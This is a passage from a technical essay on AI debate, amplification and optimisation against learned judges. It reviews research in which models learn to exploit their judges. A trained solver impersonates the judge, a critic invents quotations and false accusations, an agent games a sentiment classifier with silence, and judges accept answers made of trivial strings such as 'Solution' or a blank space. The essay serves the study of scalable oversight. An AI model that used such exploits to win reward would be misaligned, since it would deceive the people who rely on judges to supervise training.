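Irving and colleagues describe the same similarity between amplification and debate by dividing amplification into three roles: an answerer, a questioner that proposes subquestions, and a checker that combines the replies. The answerer resembles a debater and the checker resembles the judge. The questioner normally learns by copying people's subquestions. If developers instead reward it for exposing inconsistencies in the answerer's replies, amplification becomes similar to debate. They can also make debate more like amplification by training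 debaters on statements that people wrote.

"Debate-based amplification" is therefore a reasonable name for any procedure that trains M on a judge's verdict between competing copies of M, where one copy's gain is the other's loss. It counts as amplification because the debaters help the judge. Under this definition, an H who compares two answers with help from a neutral assistant is still doing approval-based amplification. The judge may be a person, another model or a trained HCH approximator, and the debaters may be amplified models, though these choices affect what training aims at.

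### Does honesty win?

The case for debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues hope that, if this is true, every Nash equilibrium of the game is honest. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. At an honest equilibrium, both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they could, because any lie would give the opponent an easy win.

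"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a photograph of a cat that the judge can't see. Each debater may reveal one pixel. Alice says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob claims the photograph shows a dog, so he says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also appear at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob has to tell another lie to keep his story consistent, and eventually they disagree about a single pixel. Alice can reveal that pixel, and one contradiction is enough for her to win.

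The rules also don't force either debater to lie. Both can defend the same answer, and either can say that the question is too hard if it can defend that claim. A debater loses if even one of its arguments is refuted, so it can't win just by making many arguments. Keeping statements short provides some protection against manipulation, because if a debater needs several turns to manipulate the judge, its opponent has time to point it out.

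Hubinger objects that false claims can be easier to defend than true ones, because they may offer fewer points of attack, have more rhetorical force or be wrong in ways too subtle to explain. He considers it a more fundamental problem that nobody knows what optimal play in debate looks like. HCH is a tree of people, so we can at least think about its parts. The best debater is whatever wins a game in which people judge arbitrary strings of characters, and we would have to be confident that it is aligned even when it plays far better than any person could.

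In the four-answer example, with the lightly assisted human as judge, the outcome depends on what a debater can explain to the judge. If the opponent can show them the flaw in c, its score falls from 10 to 3. Then b, with a score of 8, beats every other answer, and training favours it. If the flaw is too complicated to show in the space allowed, c keeps its 10 and beats b.

The opponent can also attack a good answer. Suppose c's defender makes a false but plausible criticism that lowers the judge's rating of b from 8 to 2, and the debate ends before anyone can reply. c then wins 3 to 2, even though the judge knows about its flaw. One more turn might let b's defender rebut the criticism and bring b back to 8. Extra turns therefore help the better answer win if rebuttals are easier to believe than false criticisms, but the rules don't guarantee that they are.

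*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) provides some evidence that models argue better for what they believe. This would give honest debaters an advantage, but it would favour the truth only where the models' beliefs are correct.

Irving and colleagues also point out that a judge may reject a sound argument because it contradicts their prior beliefs, and may struggle to combine many pieces of weak evidence when a debate covers only one line of argument. They describe how honest play could collapse during training. Once both debaters are honest, they have no lies to refute and may forget how. One debater can then start lying and win for a while. Rewarding both debaters when they seem honest would make this worse, because they could agree on a consistent lie. Debate's supporters have shown that honest play is optimal only under assumptions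 about the judge, so they haven't shown that debate is what Hubinger calls "outer aligned at optimum".

### Cross-examination

Tests with people in all the roles revealed weaknesses in the rules. A dishonest debater could stay vague and later choose whichever meaning was most convenient. Suppose Alice claims there are five primes between 0 and 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She says there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If Bob challenges the first count, she lists 2, 3 and 5. If he challenges the second, she lists 5 and 7. Each reply sounds fine, but together they count 5 twice. The judge never sees this because the debate follows only one of the two counts.

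*Writeup* introduced cross-examination, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues developed at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can question the copy later and quote its replies to the judge. The copy has no access to what happened afterwards, so it can't adjust its answers to fit the branch the debate took.

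In the example, Bob asks the saved copy of Alice whether her first range includes 5. If it says yes, the second range contains only one prime, 7, and Bob challenges the count for that range. If it says no, the first range contains only 2 and 3, and he challenges the first count instead. If copies of Alice give different answers, he shows the judge the inconsistency. A dishonest debater therefore has to settle all the details in advance or risk contradicting itself.

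The team also had to change how the winner was decided when debaters stated probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true, and the honest debater says so while the dishonest one says 99.99 per cent. If the winner is whoever assigned the higher probability to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. The team solved this with a scoring rule that penalises confident mistakes heavily. With a logarithmic score, the honest debater loses an average of 0.10 points and the dishonest one loses 0.18.

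### Obfuscated arguments

These changes didn't solve the most serious problem. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, report that a dishonest debater can often build a large argument with a fatal error that neither side can find. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but the honest one can only say that some step must be wrong.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a number with 2,048 binary digits that its designers made by multiplying two large primes. The question is whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater says yes and points to a mathematical test that detects such numbers without finding their factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues:

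1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.
3. Therefore, it has no prime factors.

One of the first two statements must be false, but reliably identifying it would amount to factoring the number, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. If the honest debater picks one at random, the dishonest debater splits its range into two smaller ones and the problem repeats. The dishonest debater can also copy the honest one's complaint and say there must be an error somewhere in the proof that the test works.

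Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate. The honest debater could explain that factoring is notoriously hard, so failing to find a factor means little, while an error in the proof would be much easier to find. They were more worried about the physics questions in their experiments, such as what happens to a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, someone could construct an obfuscated argument for every question they studied, and nothing obvious distinguished these arguments from honest ones.

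The dishonest debater doesn't need to know the right answer. It chooses a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the subclaim supports its answer, then supports the subclaim with another one chosen the same way. After many steps, it either is defending something true or has collected so many useful false assumptions that it can defend almost anything.

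Suppose ten rounds of halving break an argument into 1,024 small steps, one of which is wrong. If neither debater knows where the error is, a debate that follows one path finds it about once in a thousand attempts. An honest argument of the same size would pass every time, so the judge can hardly tell the two arguments apart. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make the conclusion wrong. They believe many important decisions need arguments that meet neither condition, and they think iterated amplification may have the same limitation.

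Avoiding large trees would exclude arguments that debate is meant to handle. As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, a model may reach an answer through a short calculation, while the version a person could check is too long for the model to write out. Debaters need to split up the argument so that nobody has to read the long version. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes a protocol that an honest debater can win efficiently, but the protocol requires the debaters to write out the full argument.

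### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) try to keep the short path without requiring the honest side to locate the error. Alice becomes a prover who breaks up the argument, and Bob becomes an estimator who only gives probabilities. In their code review example, Bob can say how likely each part of the program is to fail without finding the bug, and Alice has to show that he is wrong.

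A debate proceeds as follows:

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is. Alice gets a small reward if a random draw from Bob's probability agrees with her.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
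4. The system draws one combination at random from Bob's probabilities and works out whether the main claim would be true in that case. Alice gains or loses according to whether she named the right direction for Bob's error.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim to examine, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with that subclaim as the main claim.
6. When they reach a claim that a person can judge, the person's verdict takes the place of the random draw.

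In each round, Alice's reward is

w × s × (z − p)

where p is Bob's earlier probability for the claim, and z is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it doesn't. The direction s is 1 if Alice says p is too low, −1 if she says it is too high and 0 if she says it is about right. The weight w grows from round to round. Bob's reward is always the negative of Alice's.

Suppose Alice falsely claims a program works and splits this into ten subclaims that must all hold. Exactly one is false, and neither player knows which. In an ordinary recursive debate, Bob has to pick one to challenge, and Alice wins nine times out of ten. In prover-estimator debate, Bob can say that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This gives each subclaim a 90 per cent chance of being true and the main claim no chance. His probabilities are consistent, so Alice earns nothing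 in step 4.

If Alice then picks a subclaim and says 90 per cent is too low, she gains 0.1 in the nine cases out of ten where it is true and loses 0.9 in the tenth. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so on average she gets nothing for hiding the error where nobody can find it. She would have earned the small opening reward by admitting that the program doesn't work.

Bob could misuse the same freedom. Suppose all ten subclaims are true, but he says that exactly one is false. Alice picks any subclaim, says 90 per cent is too low and gains only 0.1 when the judge confirms it. If the argument has more levels, Bob can make his false doubt about each subclaim even smaller. The protocol multiplies the weight w by a number ρ in every round, so that when an honest Alice finally catches Bob, she gains more than she lost earlier.

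ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to small errors. An argument step is ρ-stable if the chance that its conclusion is wrong is at most ρ × ε whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. If a conclusion depends on ten subclaims all being true, ρ is 10. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, two thirds of the studies on a drug say it works, and the conclusion is that a majority do. At least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear, so ρ is 4 regardless of how many studies there are.

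With d levels of subclaims, an honest prover can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average. A dishonest prover can earn at most that amount multiplied by the share of questions it answers correctly, plus a small error that Bob can reduce with more computation. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the honest prover is guaranteed an average of only 1/256, so the training signal is weak. The number of debates needed to detect it grows like ρᵈ, which is 64 here. In an ordinary recursive debate where Bob challenges one of ten subclaims at random, the comparable number is 1,000.

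These guarantees hold only if the problem has a checkable proof that breaks down into claims people judge correctly. An honest prover must be able to answer every subclaim in the breakdown it uses, and at least one such breakdown must be stable. Each step must also have few subclaims, because the bound on Bob's computation grows at least as fast as 2³ᑫ for q subclaims. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. Finally, training must find a strategy for Alice that does well against Bob's best response.

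If the stability assumption fails, Bob can still defeat a false argument, but Alice may be unable to win with a true one, so the protocol may reject true claims. Mathematical proofs are an obvious problem because one wrong step can ruin them, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check those parts instead. The proof that Bob can do his job shows that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, but training would have to find him, because the method used in the proof requires the right answers and so isn't a practical way to build him.

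An earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who joined later found and fixed the error. The revised result removes one reason debate could fail, but the researchers leave tests with language models to future work. The protocol also assumes that people judge the smallest claims correctly, so it doesn't address Hubinger's worry about false claims of that size that people find persuasive.

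### Experiments without trained debaters

Win rate and judge accuracy are easy to confuse in debate experiments. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) defines a debater's win rate as the share of debates in which the judge picks its answer, averaged over both sides of each question. Judge accuracy is the share of debates between two identical debaters in which the judge picks the correct answer. Two equal debaters each win half the time, however accurate the judge is. Neither figure measures honesty. When researchers assign one debater to each side, one of them defends the wrong answer in every debate, even if the judge always picks the correct one.

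Irving and colleagues ran the first experiment on images of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed. One debater had to defend the correct digit and the other a wrong one. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4 per cent of the digits. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9 per cent of the debates. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 per cent.

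The liar had to name its false digit at the start. In a variant where it could change its answer during the game, the honest debater won only 74.4 per cent of debates with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four. This supports the idea behind cross-examination, that a liar does worse when it has to commit to a claim. The debaters planned their moves by searching through possible games with full access to the judge, so the experiment approximated optimal play. But they couldn't lie about a pixel's value, and real arguments rarely include evidence this easy to check.

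Later researchers moved to questions about long passages that only the debaters could read. According to Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' review of this work in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), early debates of one or two turns between people didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. A 2023 study led by Julian Michael found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were copies of GPT-4. In 2024, Khan and others reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that selecting the debaters for persuasiveness improved the judges' accuracy further.

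Giving the debaters a passage the judge can't see is a convenient way to imitate superior ability, but it may make debate look more effective than it is, because a debater can settle many disputes by quoting the text. In another 2024 study, *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton and others also tested debates without hidden information, and these didn't consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone. Elasky and colleagues found in 2026 that debate between untrained models helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

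*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate across a capability gap without hiding a passage from the judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, each in three turns of about 100 words. Non-experts made the 507 human decisions, and the researchers arranged for roughly half of the judges to start with a wrong belief about the general topic. They recorded each judge's answer before and after the debate. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser who defended one of the two statements.

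| What the human judges did | Correct before | Correct after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Questioned a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate and combined their answers by weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

Debate clearly helped people correct their first impressions, but they still chose the wrong statement from a pair more than 40 per cent of the time. A p-value of 1.0 gives no statistical support for Carro and colleagues' further claim that the benefit carries over to related questions.

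AI judges were much less consistent. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but appeared to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though the second change wasn't statistically significant at the usual threshold. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help. In panels of copies of the same model, judges in a correct minority gave in to the majority more often than judges in a wrong minority, even when the correct ones had started out more confident. The study measured how people and models judge today's arguments, but because nobody trained the debaters, it doesn't show what arguments models would learn to make in order to win.

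### Training the debaters

In 2024, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained language models to win debates about passages the judge could not see, and the judge became more accurate. But the debaters had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so training rewarded the same model for defending both truths and falsehoods. The judge's improvement shows only that the model improved more at arguing for right answers than for wrong ones.

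Kenton and colleagues used a design closer to the original proposal, in which no debater has to defend a wrong answer. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. One copy of the model, Alice, wrote a solution, and another, Bob, criticised it. A frozen judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob received the rest. The judge could solve only about 67 per cent of the test problems by itself. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

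When Alice was trained without debate, and the judge saw only her solution, she learned to fool the judge. Her reward rose while her accuracy eventually fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less reliable. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of her solutions included text that impersonated the judge or the critic. When she debated Bob, she didn't pick up this habit, and the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer.

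Peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent with debate and 72.6 per cent without it. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap. This small gain matters less than debate keeping accuracy near its peak, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training. But debate took longer to train, and mathematics is a favourable test because many other questions that people care about have no definite answer for a judge to find.

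Adding a turn to the debate helped when the judge was weaker. The researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before it voted and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words. Letting Alice respond to Bob's criticism then made the judge more reliable and nearly restored the accuracy reached with the ordinary judge. In preliminary tests with the ordinary judge, the extra turn made no difference. This is the best experimental evidence that longer debates can make up for weaker judges, at least across a small gap between two models of the same family.

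Alice's results are encouraging about the answers that debate produces, but Bob's behaviour casts doubt on whether debate has honest equilibria. Early in training, he often admitted when a solution was correct. By the end, he rarely did, even when instructed to, because his reward was always higher if Alice lost. He learned to point out steps she had skipped, but also to complain about trivial ambiguities in the problem. With the weakened judge, he invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question. When Alice could reply, she used capital letters and made accusations of her own.

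Bob also had to stay within a limit of at most 150 words. In early runs without a limit, his criticisms grew much longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long replies. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players. Their limits prevented this but also left Bob less room to explain a subtle mistake. The four-answer example has the same problem, since c wins if its flaw doesn't fit in the space allowed.

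In 2026, Wells and colleagues trained debaters on easier mathematics problems. They also found that answers became more accurate while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms. According to Kenton and colleagues, that model could already solve most of the problems, so its developers had to limit how long it could reason. The same year, Gould and colleagues approximated training by choosing the best of many sampled arguments. They found that a round of criticism improved accuracy but optimising the critic added little.

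In one test, Kenton and colleagues examined dishonest intentions more directly by instructing Alice to give wrong answers. Training overcame the instruction until she solved problems about as well as before. The test was mild, because the instruction was only part of the prompt, and a model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might be harder to correct.

They also trained Bob separately, using the correct answers. He learned to say accurately whether a solution was right, but he improved only slowly when his reward depended on convincing the weaker judge of the true verdict.

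## Imitating HCH first and then optimising for its approval

When Hubinger defined imitative and approval-based amplification in 2020, he added that amplification could be used in other ways. In his first example, developers train an HCH approximator by imitation, then use reinforcement learning to train another model to maximise the approximator's approval. He suggested that the approximator could also judge debates. Hubinger didn't think researchers should concentrate on such schemes yet, but he saw them as a way to build on imitative amplification if it turned out to be too weak alone.

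J denotes the approximator and M the new model. In the first stage, which is ordinary imitative amplification, J learns to copy the answers of Amp(J′), where J′ is a frozen earlier copy of J.

The developers then freeze J and train M on J's ratings:

L(M) = −(the average, over questions q, of J("How good is M(q) as an answer to q?"))

J can only do this job if the first stage included rating questions. For example, H might have to rate "sugar is about six times as soluble as salt" as an answer to the solubility question. H asks J′ how much of each substance dissolves in a litre of water, sees that the claim is right and gives it a 10. J learns to give the 10 directly. People do all their work in the first stage, so J can rate millions of answers in the second without anyone reading them.

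### What a perfect optimiser would produce

If J matched HCH exactly, the best possible M would be T, the function from the earlier comparison of limits that gives the answer HCH would rate highest.

In the four-answer example, exact HCH rates b highest, so M gives b, whereas imitation alone would give a. The two-stage scheme therefore keeps the main attraction of approval-based amplification.

The scheme also avoids the problem of assistants that say whatever earns approval, because only M learns to do this, and M never helps anyone rate its answers. The drawback is that M's discoveries never improve the judge. M can be rewarded for finding an answer that HCH would recognise as excellent, but not for finding one whose merits HCH would miss.

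With a real approximator, the outcome is much worse. J rates the answers at 6, 8.5, 4 and 10, so an M that searches without limit outputs d, the string that exploits J's error and has a true quality of 0.

Better imitation would remove this error, but exact HCH might have weaknesses too. The example has only four answers, while M chooses from every string it can write. With 100 possible characters, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 characters. If exact HCH would give a 10 to even one worthless string, perhaps one that corrupts its readers, T will find it. This scheme needs HCH to rate every possible string sensibly, whereas imitation needs it only to write good answers to sensible questions. So even if HCH is aligned, as Hubinger argues, T might not be.

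### Why the guarantee from imitation lapses

In the first stage, J's mistakes matter roughly in proportion to how often they come up. Suppose J overrates one answer in a billion by 10 points and rates the rest perfectly. By any ordinary measure, J is then an almost perfect copy of HCH's judgement. Its average error is 0.00000001 points, and a test on a million typical answers would have about one chance in a thousand of including one that J overrates.

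That average is irrelevant in the second stage, because M produces the answers that J rates, and training pushes M towards whatever J rates too highly. J's training examples came from answers that people and earlier models tended to write, so J has had little or no training on the strange strings that M may find. The proof that perfect imitation leads to HCH required zero loss on all questions, including "How good is d as an answer to q?", but nobody had any reason to put that question in the training data.

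The change also turns inner alignment failures in the first stage into outer alignment failures in the second. The first stage may produce a J that imitates HCH on the training questions but has learned some other rule. Once J is part of M's loss function, that fault is a flaw in M's objective, and an M that pursued the objective perfectly would exploit it.

### Penalising distance from the imitator

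William_S warned in 2019 that repeated reinforcement learning updates could make a model behave very differently from the people it first learned from, and suggested limiting how far its behaviour could change. Developers commonly do this by starting M as a copy of the imitator and subtracting a penalty from M's reward for diverging from the imitator.

Let p(y) be the probability that the imitator gives answer y, π(y) the probability that M gives it, and R(y) the judge's score. M is then trained to maximise

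Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/p(y))

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of M from the imitator, measured in nats, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum by adding the condition that the probabilities sum to 1 and setting the derivative for each answer to zero. This gives R(y) − β ln(π(y)/p(y)) = a constant, and therefore

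π(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the same formula as a belief update. The imitator gives the prior probability of each answer, and each answer's score acts as evidence for it.

Suppose the imitator gives a with probability 0.90, b with 0.09, c with about 0.01 and d with one in a billion. At β = 1, b's 2.5-point lead in score over a multiplies its odds relative to a by e²·⁵, or about 12, so b goes from a tenth as likely as a to slightly more likely. The table shows what happens as the penalty gets weaker.

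| Strength of penalty | Share of a | Share of b | Share of d | J's average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator, before optimisation | 90% | 9% | almost 0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| β = 1 | 45% | 55% | almost 0 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| β = 0.2 | almost 0 | almost 100% | almost 0 | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| β = 0.1 | almost 0 | 96% | 4% | 8.6 | 8.7 |
| β = 0.05 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 100% | 10.0 | 0.0 |

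A moderate penalty gives nearly all the benefit of optimisation without the exploit. But developers who see only J's scores can't tell when to stop lowering β, because J's average score keeps rising as β falls. Between β = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the score rises slightly although the true quality has already begun to drop. At β = 0.08, d already has a share of 61 per cent.

The calculation also depends on how rare the exploit is and how badly J can overrate an answer, neither of which anyone would know in practice. If the imitator gave d once in a million answers instead of once in a billion, d's share at β = 0.1 would be 97 per cent instead of 4. A bounded scale is a real safeguard, because a score of 10 makes d harmless at β = 1, but if J's scale had no upper limit and J gave d a score of 30, d would dominate even then.

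### An imitator that cannot rule things out

Cohen and colleagues argue that such exploits will often be less rare than we would like. An imitator's training data can't rule out that the human will start following some simple rule in a new situation, so a careful imitator gives the rule a small but real probability, even if the human would never follow it. Reinforcement learning can then find the rule and amplify it. For an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data, they prove that a nearly optimal policy can stay within a modest KL budget by waiting for an event that has never happened before. The required budget depends on the length of the program needed to describe the reward and the event. It grows extremely slowly with more training data, because simple events keep happening for the first time.

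They tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation while Mixtral played the student. A small sentiment classifier, rather than an HCH approximator, judged the student's replies, and the agent earned more reward for more positive ones. The agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation, measured against Mixtral's own predictions of what a teacher would write.

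With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. The classifier rated an empty reply as neutral, worth half the maximum reward, and the agent collected this repeatedly. It switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. Most of the KL divergence came at the start. Once the conversation had fallen silent, Mixtral also predicted more silence, so continuing added very little divergence. With 10 nats, the agent shifted towards the same behaviour, but with less success. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the unoptimised model to the 20-nat agent 89 per cent of the time.

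A budget of 10 nats is less strict than it sounds, because it lets the agent always behave in a way that the imitator would show in only about one in 22,000 conversations (e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026). Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher responds to a student with repeated silence in even that many real conversations. In the four-answer example, always giving b requires about 2.4 nats and always giving d about 20.7, so a budget of 10 nats would prevent M from always giving d but allow it to do so about 45 per cent of the time.

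The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps several plausible models of the human and gives each answer the lowest probability any of them gives it. Suppose one model gives a, b, c and d probabilities of 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 and two in a billion, and another gives 0.92, 0.07, 0.01 and 0. The pessimistic imitator uses 0.90, 0.07, 0.01 and 0. These add up to 0.98, and in the remaining 2 per cent of cases the imitator asks a person for help. With a finite KL budget, M can now never give d, however highly J rates it.

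If the true model of the human is among the plausible ones, a limit on M's distance from the pessimistic imitator is at least as strict as the same limit on its distance from the human. Pessimistic imitation fits the two-stage scheme because developers already have to build an imitator. But the ideal version can't be computed, and Cohen and colleagues know of no practical approximation they would trust where mistakes could be catastrophic. The method could also rule out b if just one plausible model assigns zero probability to HCH writing it.

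### Quantilisation

Wei Dai's alternative to maximisation is quantilisation, which sorts all possible answers by J's score, keeps the best ones until together they make up a fraction f of the imitator's probability, and chooses among them in proportion to how often the imitator gives them. No answer can become more than 1/f times as common as it is among the imitator's answers. The average harm from M's answers is therefore at most 1/f times the average harm from the imitator's, for any kind of harm, including kinds that nobody has thought to measure.

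With f = 1 per cent, M gives d once in ten million answers and b in almost all the rest, so the average quality is 9.0. With f = 50 per cent, the best half of the imitator's answers is mostly a, and the average quality is about 6.5. With f equal to one in a billion, only d is left. Choosing f thus involves the same kind of trade-off as choosing β.

Quantilisation has the clear advantage of using only the order of the scores, so a rating of 30 helps d no more than a rating of 10. A KL penalty sets no fixed limit on how many times more common an answer can become.

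However, this protection applies only to a single round of selection from a fixed imitator. If developers train a new imitator on the best 1 per cent of answers each round, the effect builds up, as it does with repeatedly copying the best of ten. The probability of d grows a hundredfold per round, and after five rounds M gives only d. The bound also offers little assurance if the imitator is already unsafe, or if its ordinary answers contain many different exploits that are each rare but together common.

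### How much optimisation a learned judge can withstand

Experiments on reward models measure this problem most directly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model as the "gold" standard in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, and optimised language models against these smaller models. The smaller models did not approximate HCH, but the set-up has a similar structure, in which the gold model corresponds to exact HCH and each smaller model to J.

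The gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. The gold score followed t(α − κt) for choosing the best of many answers and t(α − κ ln t) for reinforcement learning, where t is the square root of M's KL divergence from its starting point and α and κ are fitted constants. The best-of-many formula, fitted to samples of up to 1,000 answers, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger judges and more data delayed the fall, but judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

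A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early, in that it changed how far the model moved along the curve without changing the curve itself. Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings. They also note that their models were too weak to manipulate the judge deliberately. The experiment measured only the gap between the small judge and the gold model, so it could not detect any gap between the gold model and what people really want. That second gap corresponds to a weakness in exact HCH.

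Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far developers should optimise for a given amount of data. In their simplified model, the true quality of each answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the judge has learned from m comparisons and M has a KL budget of K nats, the average gain in true quality is at most

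σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pm)})

where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given question. If p = 1, 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 5.2σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise this only to 5.6σ. A sensible KL budget therefore grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, and spending more than that only gives M room to exploit the judge.

The researchers trained judges with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on choices made by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Again, none was an HCH approximator. The square-root-of-a-logarithm rule explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results, and held across different judge sizes, with noisy labels and under both optimisation methods they tried. Their theory assumes that someone chose the comparisons without knowing which answers would turn out to be good, so it describes a frozen judge better than one that gets new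 examples aimed at its mistakes.

### Judges that accept a blank space

Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, was an early large-scale use of a model's judgement as a training signal. A language model compared pairs of answers according to written principles, and the developers used its preferences for reinforcement learning. The model didn't imitate a human with an assistant, but the work showed that developers could replace much of the human rating with model ratings.

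Later work found that such judges can be very easy to fool. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered this when a training run collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was used to check whether an answer matched a reference solution. The model in training stopped solving the problems and instead wrote openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge accepted as correct.

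They then had a range of judges assess ten trivial responses, including a blank space and a colon, to five sets of reasoning problems. For comparison, they measured how well the judges agreed with people on 500 ordinary answers, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

| Judge | Agreement with people on ordinary answers | Trivial responses accepted, average | Highest rate for one response on one set |
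|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Master-RM-7B, trained to resist | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

None of these judges approximates HCH, and they had an easier job than J would, because they could see a reference solution. Even so, Qwen2.5-72B accepted most of the empty answers, although it agreed closely with people on ordinary ones. We should expect this when someone tests a judge on typical answers and then optimises against it. The exploits were also simple strings that a model could find without much search, so it may be optimistic to assume that exploits are as rare as one in a billion.

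Having the judge reason more did not reliably stop it from accepting trivial responses. When Qwen2.5-72B reasoned step by step and took a majority vote over five attempts, the share of trivial responses it accepted fell from 51 to 5 per cent on one set of problems, but rose from 88 to 96 per cent on a set of school arithmetic problems.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a somewhat better result for judges trained to reason. Models were optimised against small Qwen3 judges, which were also not HCH approximators, and then rated by a much larger judge. Models trained against judges that didn't reason earned very high rewards from those judges, while their ratings from the larger judge collapsed. With reasoning judges, the larger judge's ratings peaked higher and fell less sharply, but they still declined as training continued. For the two-stage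 scheme, this suggests that Amp(J), which breaks down each rating question, might withstand more optimisation than J answering in one step, though it would also make every rating slower.

### Retraining the judge

Developers can also update the judge as M finds weaknesses in it. In the four-answer example, they could collect M's current answers, have H rate them with J's help, and train J on the new ratings. H sees that d is meaningless and gives it 0. Once J has learned this, b has the highest score, at least until M finds another exploit.

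Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit, assuming that α and κ stay the same after each retraining and that the distances travelled add up. If developers split a distance t into k equal parts and use a fresh judge for each, the final gold score rises by κt ln k. Under these assumptions, the best score is k times as high and occurs k times as far from the start, because each fresh judge allows the same maximum gain over the same distance. They did not test this, and they expected it to break down when the steps become very short.

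The target that the retrained judge converges to depends on who helps H. If only J helps, the raters still include no approval maximisers, and T remains the scheme's target. If M also helps, because it has become the more capable assistant, the scheme becomes approval-based amplification. Even without M's help, H now has to read answers that M selected for their effect on an imitation of H. Obvious exploits such as d disappear first. The exploits that survive also work on H, and retraining on H's mistaken ratings would teach J to approve of them.

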